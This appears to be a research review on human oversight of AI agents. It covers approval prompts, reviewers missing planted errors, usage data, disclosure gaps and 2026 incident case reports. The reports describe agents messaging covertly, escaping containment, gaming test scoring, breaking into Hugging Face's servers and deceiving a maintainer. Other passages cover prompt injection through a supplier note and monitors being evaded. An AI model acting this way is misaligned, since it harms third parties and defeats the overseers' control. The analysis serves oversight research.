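Many agents ask the user to approve an action before taking it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this safeguard on requests that often looked harmless. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that the request is wrong.

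Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, six of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43% with a prompt that showed the exact details of the action, and to 33% with one that added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps. A fourth version organised the same facts around the action's consequences, and people who saw it approved 24%. With only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two could be chance, though the overall trend is clearer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth version instead of 16, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. At that pace, one person would need over nine hours to approve the furniture maker's 1,000 daily actions.

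In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these overreaching actions. When an AI model had already let the routine actions through, people approved 46% of the overreaching ones, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter.

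Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. It is more worrying that 35% let it read private messages, although the messages in the simulation were not their own.

The sessions in these two studies averaged between about 10 and 20 minutes, so the reviewers were fairly fresh. Everyday users get tired of prompts and turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures do not show how common that mode is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),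 a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that asks less often because it treats them as a sign of growing trust could therefore be wrong.

### How many planted errors people catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent introduced a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

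In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program should have subtracted refunds from a customer's charges but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced an obviously wrong balance. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

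Programming skill helped a good deal, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A recent failure may also have helped. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is only a hint, but it fits the earlier finding that steady reliability makes people less watchful.

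A clearer display does not necessarily make people more accurate at judging an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. They found errors faster than with an ordinary record of the agent's steps, but their accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, rating their confidence at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Some of the green check marks beside the requirements were wrong, which may have contributed. The study was small, but it suggests that users' confidence is a poor measure of how well a display works.

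People catch far fewer errors when nobody has told them to look for them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, although 75% were confident they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

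A low catch rate can also reflect a division of labour. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a human working with a lead agent and several subordinate agents. In three experiments, the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. This division is reasonable if somebody also looks for errors that both kinds of check would miss.

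### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies now design and deploy agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goal while approving actions, judging the agent's steps and anticipating the consequences. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. The agent also does the work that used to keep users' skills fresh. This is Bainbridge's irony again, with the added problem that training could make it worse.

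Developers often train models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond to them. Tired supervisors approve quickly, and if the developer counts their approvals as successes, training will favour whatever gets quick approvals, such as confident summaries, simplified plans and fewer interruptions. These make later supervisors less careful, so their approvals are less informative. This amounts to reward hacking that exploits the human rater, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

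The evidence for this argument is uneven. Practitioners do approve out of fatigue, and the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did raise confidence without much improving accuracy. But Mitchell and colleagues have not observed the complete loop and present it only as a possibility. Some of the best evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time.

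Some supervisors have improved with practice. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which the unaided accuracy of a pool of fact-checkers rose from 75% to 83% as they gained experience. Both groups kept doing the checking themselves. People may therefore get worse at supervising mainly when they stop practising and never find out what they missed, conditions an employer can change.

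Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose address those conditions. Developers could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption behind an approval. They could also group related actions into one review. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks, and have staff regularly do the task without AI. They could also make sure that reviewers do not benefit from approving, and plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to slow them down.

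They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. The improvement with practice supports this objection more than they acknowledge. Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can mislead and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

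The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training agents on approvals from worn-out supervisors could make matters worse. A weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss. As agents make fewer mistakes, each hour of review prevents less harm and reviewers grow less alert, so a company could reasonably move its people from approving agents' actions to setting limits on them.

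### Limits set before the agent runs

Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. Monitoring is the step that automation makes hardest, so they would shift human judgement to the steps before and after it. The supervisor gives the agent rules and also tells it what to weigh when the rules give no answer.

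The obvious difficulty is a situation that nobody foresaw. Suppose the agent that handles the research leader's correspondence declines meetings for a week, each time for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away are students she supervises. She has no rule about students, so she adds one when she reviews the week and sees the pattern, by which time the students have lost a few days. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom had a plausible reason to ask. Reviewing the week does not help much here, because she cannot get the copies back.

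The agent is supposed to hand back unfamiliar or uncertain cases, but it first has to recognise them. In reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues, models did not consistently get better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, so this safeguard is weak on its own. A limit on the agent's effects handles surprises better than a list of forbidden situations. If the agent may send only two confidential files a week without approval, the limit stops it at the third request, whatever the reason. Such a limit will sometimes block useful work. Baum and colleagues accept that this kind of oversight may be impossible for some agents, and say that companies should then wait to deploy them.

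Yan's experiment also tested whether ordinary people use such limits well. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was running. They approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Selection explains part of the increase over 40%, because the "never" rules had already blocked some requests that stricter people would have refused. Even counting those requests, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. The comparison is also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra participants for this group only.

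The categories were also very broad. Choosing "never" for spending would have stopped the agent from booking the required airport ride, so "ask" was often the sensible choice. So the result is better evidence against coarse rules than against a specific payment cap set by a finance manager. The few "never" rules did block 31 excessive actions without anyone having to stay alert.

### Help from AI assistants

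If people cannot read everything an agent does, another AI system could read it for them. Trials suggest that this can work, but that the results depend heavily on what the second system shows people.

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that judged sentences correctly 88% of the time, compared with 75% for people, but people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Sending only those to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89%. The researchers then tested nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Showing people search results and quoted evidence raised their individual accuracy from 69% to 73% and the combined system's accuracy to 91%. When the AI added its reasoning and verdict, people did better if it was right and worse if it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Once the fact-checkers had more practice,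 the evidence no longer helped them, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

An assistant that gives recommendations can still help if people can check them easily. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where court attorneys spend about four minutes on each. They audited 188 cases that the court had decided for the creditor and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. They then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant passages in the files. In a trial with 66 law students, the students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster when they used it. The students gained most on requirements that involved long searches through documents.

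Neither trial involved an agent that was still acting, or one that might mislead its supervisor. Hossain and colleagues came closer to these conditions with a monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from, without relying on the agent's own account. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, unsafe outcomes fell from 43% to 5% for one agent, with little loss of legitimate work. In their other test, volunteers shown accurate summaries of the same kind of evidence still approved 24% of unsafe requests. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that blocking a violation may be safer than asking a person when software can recognise it.

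### From volunteers to professionals

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or stays conceptual, and has become disconnected from practice. Professionals should do better than volunteers in some ways. They know the work, and the programming experiment suggests that skill matters a lot. They also face real consequences, whereas one participant in that experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. But professionals have deadlines too, and the court attorneys had only four minutes per case.

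The share of errors people catch may depend more on how rare the errors are than on who looks for them. Half of the requests were unsafe in one approval experiment, and seven of 18 were excessive in the other, while an agent at work might make thousands of acceptable requests for every bad one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Professionals supervising agents at work could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the volunteers in the approval experiments, even if the professionals are better at the job.

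Short experiments provide even less evidence about supervising many agents for months. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people using a specially designed interface ran an average of 3.25 coding agents at once, about one more than without it. They also expected to supervise more agents comfortably in future. But people willing to run another agent won't necessarily notice its mistakes, as shown by the confident programmers whose code had hidden defects.

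An employer could find out whether reviewers catch fewer errors over time by regularly planting errors in their work. Airports already test their screeners by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 200 requests a day, one of which is a planted error. In a month of 20 working days, the group would face 200 planted errors, enough to estimate its catch rate to within about seven percentage points. After six months, the employer could tell whether the rate had fallen substantially since the first month.

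## Observation: how much autonomy AI agents have in use

Usage records show how people use agents at work, where they choose their own settings and nobody reminds them to be careful. Volunteers in an experiment, by contrast, know that researchers are studying them and cannot change how the agent works. However, many of the best published usage figures come from a company that sells agents.

### Approving less and interrupting more

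Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions the researchers could follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Claude. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

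A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

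A 45-minute turn isn't directly comparable to METR's longer estimates of what agents can do, because METR measures how long a task would take a person. An agent that does five hours of human work in 20 minutes has a 20-minute turn. Turn length is also becoming a less useful measure. Anthropic's November guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act.

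People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and it argues against laws that would require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the experiments on tired and hasty approvers also support it. The differences could also arise because experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and because people who never trusted the agent may have stopped using it.

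The interruption rate does not measure whether people stepped in soon enough. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). If a user interrupts 90 turns out of 1,000, and the agent starts to do something harmful in ten of the 1,000, the rate is 9% whether the user prevents all ten harmful actions or none. If the agent emails the wrong customer 20 seconds into a turn and the user stops it at 30 seconds, the interruption counts as oversight even though the email has gone. To measure oversight properly, a company would have to record when each harmful action happened and whether the user interrupted before it.

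Approval rates are hard to interpret too. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a careful reviewer might have approved about as many. But Anthropic also found that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. In auto mode, a model that classifies actions by risk does much of this checking.

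On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of Anthropic's plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. That is plausible, given how well Hossain and colleagues' automatic monitor did compared with their volunteers. But the change makes the February figures hard to compare with later ones. The users in those figures who switched to automatic approval were overriding a default that asked them about every action. Since August, many people may have had automatic checking without choosing it, so a higher rate of automatic approval would be poor evidence of greater trust. A larger Anthropic study, of about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, ended in April, before the change.

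### The stakes of each action

The sample of tool calls covers many more kinds of work than Claude Code does. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Apparent human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none.

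If a company's agents take 200,000 actions an hour, even 0.8% would be 1,600 actions an hour. A clumsy email to one customer and a transfer that empties the company's account also count equally toward the percentage.

Anthropic tried to capture such differences by having Claude score each call's risk from 1 to 10, then averaging the scores for similar calls. Most averages were low. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the financial trades agents ordered went through, and they suspect that many apparent data thefts were security tests. They also excluded any kind of task that too few customers performed, which protects privacy but could hide a rare and dangerous use. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test work before releasing it. Finance and customer service each made up a few percent, so the averages are weak evidence about agents in those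 fields.

### How much work agents do

Hardware limits how many agents can run at once. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated this limit for the research group Epoch AI from chip sales and an index of how well different chips run AI models. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because the index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If agents' work grew as fast as capacity and the number of reviewers stayed the same, a company that checked 1% of its agents' actions would check about 0.2% a year later.

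Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of memory chips to estimate how many agents the hardware made over the next two years could support. Their estimate is tens to hundreds of millions using today's most capable models. They also ask whether there will be enough work for that many agents, so some of this capacity may go unused.

Evidence on actual use comes mostly from AI companies, which are probably far ahead of everyone else. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that this is a share of code, not of staff. It is also a poor measure of autonomy, because an engineer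 may have planned the program and read every line.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring who directs the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July. Claude examined how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model graded each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

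The increase would still be large if the estimate were off by a factor of six, but the exact figure deserves caution because a model grading the kind of work it does itself may overlook mistakes it would also make. Redactions in METR's assessment make the figure hard for outsiders to check, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company.

The same figures show that people see little of this work. In August, an automatic system checked over a billion decisions by Anthropic's internal agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. That count does not measure how many harmful actions got through. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People receive the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, which may be a sensible use of their time if the ranking is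 good.

### What developers disclose

For most other agents, outsiders depend on what developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. According to the Index's *Further Details* page, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Evaluating the agent itself matters because its tools, memory and permissions can make it dangerous even if the underlying model passed its tests.

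The developers of 20 agents documented a way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four others that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the furniture maker used such a platform, stopping a faulty invoice agent might also stop the agent that answers customers, which would give the clerk a reason to hesitate before stopping it.

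Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index from documents and did not test the agents, so it can't show whether a documented stop button works or whether an agent has a working one that isn't documented. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. Some products will have changed since. The Index is therefore better evidence of how little customers and regulators can check than of how unsafe the agents are.

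### What organisations mean by control

To control its agents, a company has to know which ones it is running. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. The figure does not show whether those companies could list their agents or stop them. The Index gives indirect reason to doubt that they could, because 12 of its 30 agents provided no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

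A survey could get better answers by asking for evidence of control than by asking managers whether they feel in control. It could ask for a list of agents with the person responsible for each, the date someone last practised stopping an agent, and how long that took.

The wording also matters, because people mean different things by "control". *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two Reddit forums that became active on 30 January 2026. One was for people running agents with OpenClaw. The other was about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. Shi and DiFranzo collected 2,733 posts and comments up to 6 February and used software to group the discussions by topic.

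When OpenClaw users discussed human control, they mainly meant limiting what an agent could do, through permissions, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. Discussions of control in the Moltbook forum were more about accountability and legitimacy, such as who was responsible for an agent's posts and whether readers should trust them. An agent could have one kind of control without the other. For example, it might be unable to spend more than $100 but have no named person who answers for it.

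The study covers about a week on one website, and its numbers only weakly support the contrast. The statistics show that the two forums discussed different things, but a single analyst decided what each topic was about. That analyst labelled the topic covering 79% of the Moltbook discussions "reliability/execution risk", which does not fit well with the conclusion that people there cared mostly about legitimacy.

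### Agents that developers cannot see

Nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Observation is easier in one way because these three companies process most of the agents' requests. But Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. It may see one request to read a confidential file and another to send an email without knowing that they belong to the same task. It also can't see whether the customer has someone check the result later. The Index leaves out agents companies build only for their own use, so neither source gives a full picture of private deployments.

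The developer of an open-weight model may not see any requests. Download counts are a poor substitute because one download can lead to a thousand running copies or none. The developer also cannot recall old copies, so after fixing a dangerous fault, it may not know how many faulty copies are still running. If an open-source framework such as OpenClaw runs on a closed model, however, that model's developer still processes the requests.

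The deployer of an open-weight agent can still keep logs and stop its own copies, and a company that rents it computers may notice unusual activity. Banks and websites see what the agent does on their systems, but may not recognise it as an agent. Even among the prominent products in the Index, 21 of 30 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary browser would. Estimates based on chip sales include open-weight agents, which also need chips, but cannot show what the agents are doing.

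Open weights let independent researchers study a model, so outsiders may know more about its capabilities than about how people use it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If someone did the same on their own computers, the model's developer would have no usage records, and the first evidence might be a victim's report.

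## Case reports: incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

The best-documented attack by AI agents so far became public on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it during testing. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

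### A test that reached another company

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software, without some of the safeguards in its customers' versions. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a small part.

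*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most 6% of them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute.

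The agents were trying to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

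Whether people lost control of the agents depends on the definition. For weeks nobody could reliably direct or constrain them, which fits the EU code's wording. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition excludes the case because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident is only a "deviation" unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion, and no published figure comes near that. That label fits awkwardly with OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot", because the scale counts actual damage and leaves out harm that nearly happened.

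### Sixty-eight days

Unauthorised communication between agents began on 12 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to the truth came on 19 July.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | 14 | Agents reach the internet; around this time a team at OpenAI notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | 46 | A security alert; on-call staff see no need to stop the test |
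| 5 July | 54 | Another alert; staff find that agents have taken over an internal service |
| 7 July | 56 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | 57 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | 60 | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19 July | 68 | A further alert leads to a full investigation |
| 20 July | 69 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

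A duty to report could not have helped in the first two weeks, when apparently nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything. Separate identities for the agents might have helped, because many of them shared one login to an internal service, which made them harder to tell apart. OpenAI removed that login only in July. On 13 and 26 May, agents also used exposed logins belonging to Hugging Face users, although OpenAI has found no link between the use on 26 May and the later attack. A duty to tell the affected company could have alerted Hugging Face six weeks early, provided somebody at OpenAI had noticed that activity.

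By late May, a team had seen an agent exchanging messages and accessing the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the July response either did not know that the agent had exchanged messages or did not understand what that meant. If every team had been required to report such behavior to one named person with the power to stop the runs, the incident might have ended 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face.

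The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because the staff on call worked out much of what was happening. They traced the alert to the test and to the agents' improvised messages, then advised that the test could continue. How careless this was depends partly on how many similar alerts they handled that month, and how many of those were harmless. OpenAI has since reversed the default for the most severe alerts, so staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have stopped the June test only if someone had classed the alert as that severe.

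On 5 July OpenAI staff took the compromised service offline and closed the holes they knew about, and the next day they reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were back on the internet by a new route. OpenAI had promptly followed security teams' established practice for reporting software flaws, but it had no equally firm practice for dealing with the behaviour of the agents that had found the flaw. An outside reviewer with no stake in getting the test results would probably have made the most difference. The reviewer could have asked why the agents were attacking the service at all, and withheld approval for a restart until there was an answer.

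A reporting deadline alone would have helped less. Even if the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches had started on 5 July, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the attack, and few regulators could have read it and acted overnight.

Hugging Face's own investigation then supplied some of the missing evidence. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July the two compared findings and found they had been tracking some of the same stolen logins. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If it already had that name on 17 July, a channel for exchanging such clues could have let them make the connection three days earlier. The delay mattered because the agents were still extending their access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This activity set off the alert, so if the agents had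 stopped when they finished with Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the incident only from Hugging Face.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Nobody had switched such monitoring on for these tests. The claim is plausible but a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour with hindsight. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

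The shutdown also took time. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that all work with that family of models had ended, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use.

### Other tests, and two ordinary accidents

Nine days after OpenAI's alert, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm.

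AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. That hour isn't comparable with OpenAI's 68 days, which are counted from the start of the behaviour rather than from an alert. AISI's agents had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anybody noticed. The more revealing difference is that AISI stopped all related tests as soon as it understood what one agent had done, whereas OpenAI let its test continue after the June alert.

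AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had not escaped. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. A mistake in some of the instructions also led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

There were warnings before both cases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information for a report METR published in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks. *AI Agents Escape Containment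 and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in the public AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents entered outside companies' systems during security tests.

Agents in ordinary use have caused simpler kinds of damage. The deleted database that Stix and colleagues class as a deviation belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. In July 2025, he was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that he could not restore the records, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. In the same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move files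 into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder, did not detect the failure, and moved the files anyway, so they overwrote one another.

Both agents had permission to destroy things that mattered, and neither accident required hacking skill or a goal that conflicted with the user's. Replit could easily have separated its databases beforehand.

### Misaligned agents or a careless company

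In September 2026 the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), reports that the incident combined a misaligned goal, enough capability and a permissive environment. Bengio and colleagues had listed much the same three conditions in February. The panel accepts that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do.

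Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a company's conduct as a technical mystery. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and does little to enforce the rules. They would rely on liability, which doesn't depend on a contested theory about catastrophe. They also ask why the panel chose this incident, and why it treated agents as a new class of risk when the failures of design and oversight were familiar.

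Much of the record supports them. OpenAI set impossible tasks, left its monitoring off, resumed tests two days after finding a serious compromise and failed to act on what a team had seen in May. Its later experiments also support them. When OpenAI ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100, and a company decides whether to use those protections. They might not be enough on their own, though. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack without them, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten agents that attack.

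Other facts are difficult to explain by carelessness alone. The instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target, so the agents broke a stated rule, although OpenAI did not enforce it. OpenAI found that attempts to get around the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then rewarded them. Some agents that came across the messages declined to take part, so the set-up did not make taking part inevitable. When OpenAI closed the known holes in July, the agents found others within about a day. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

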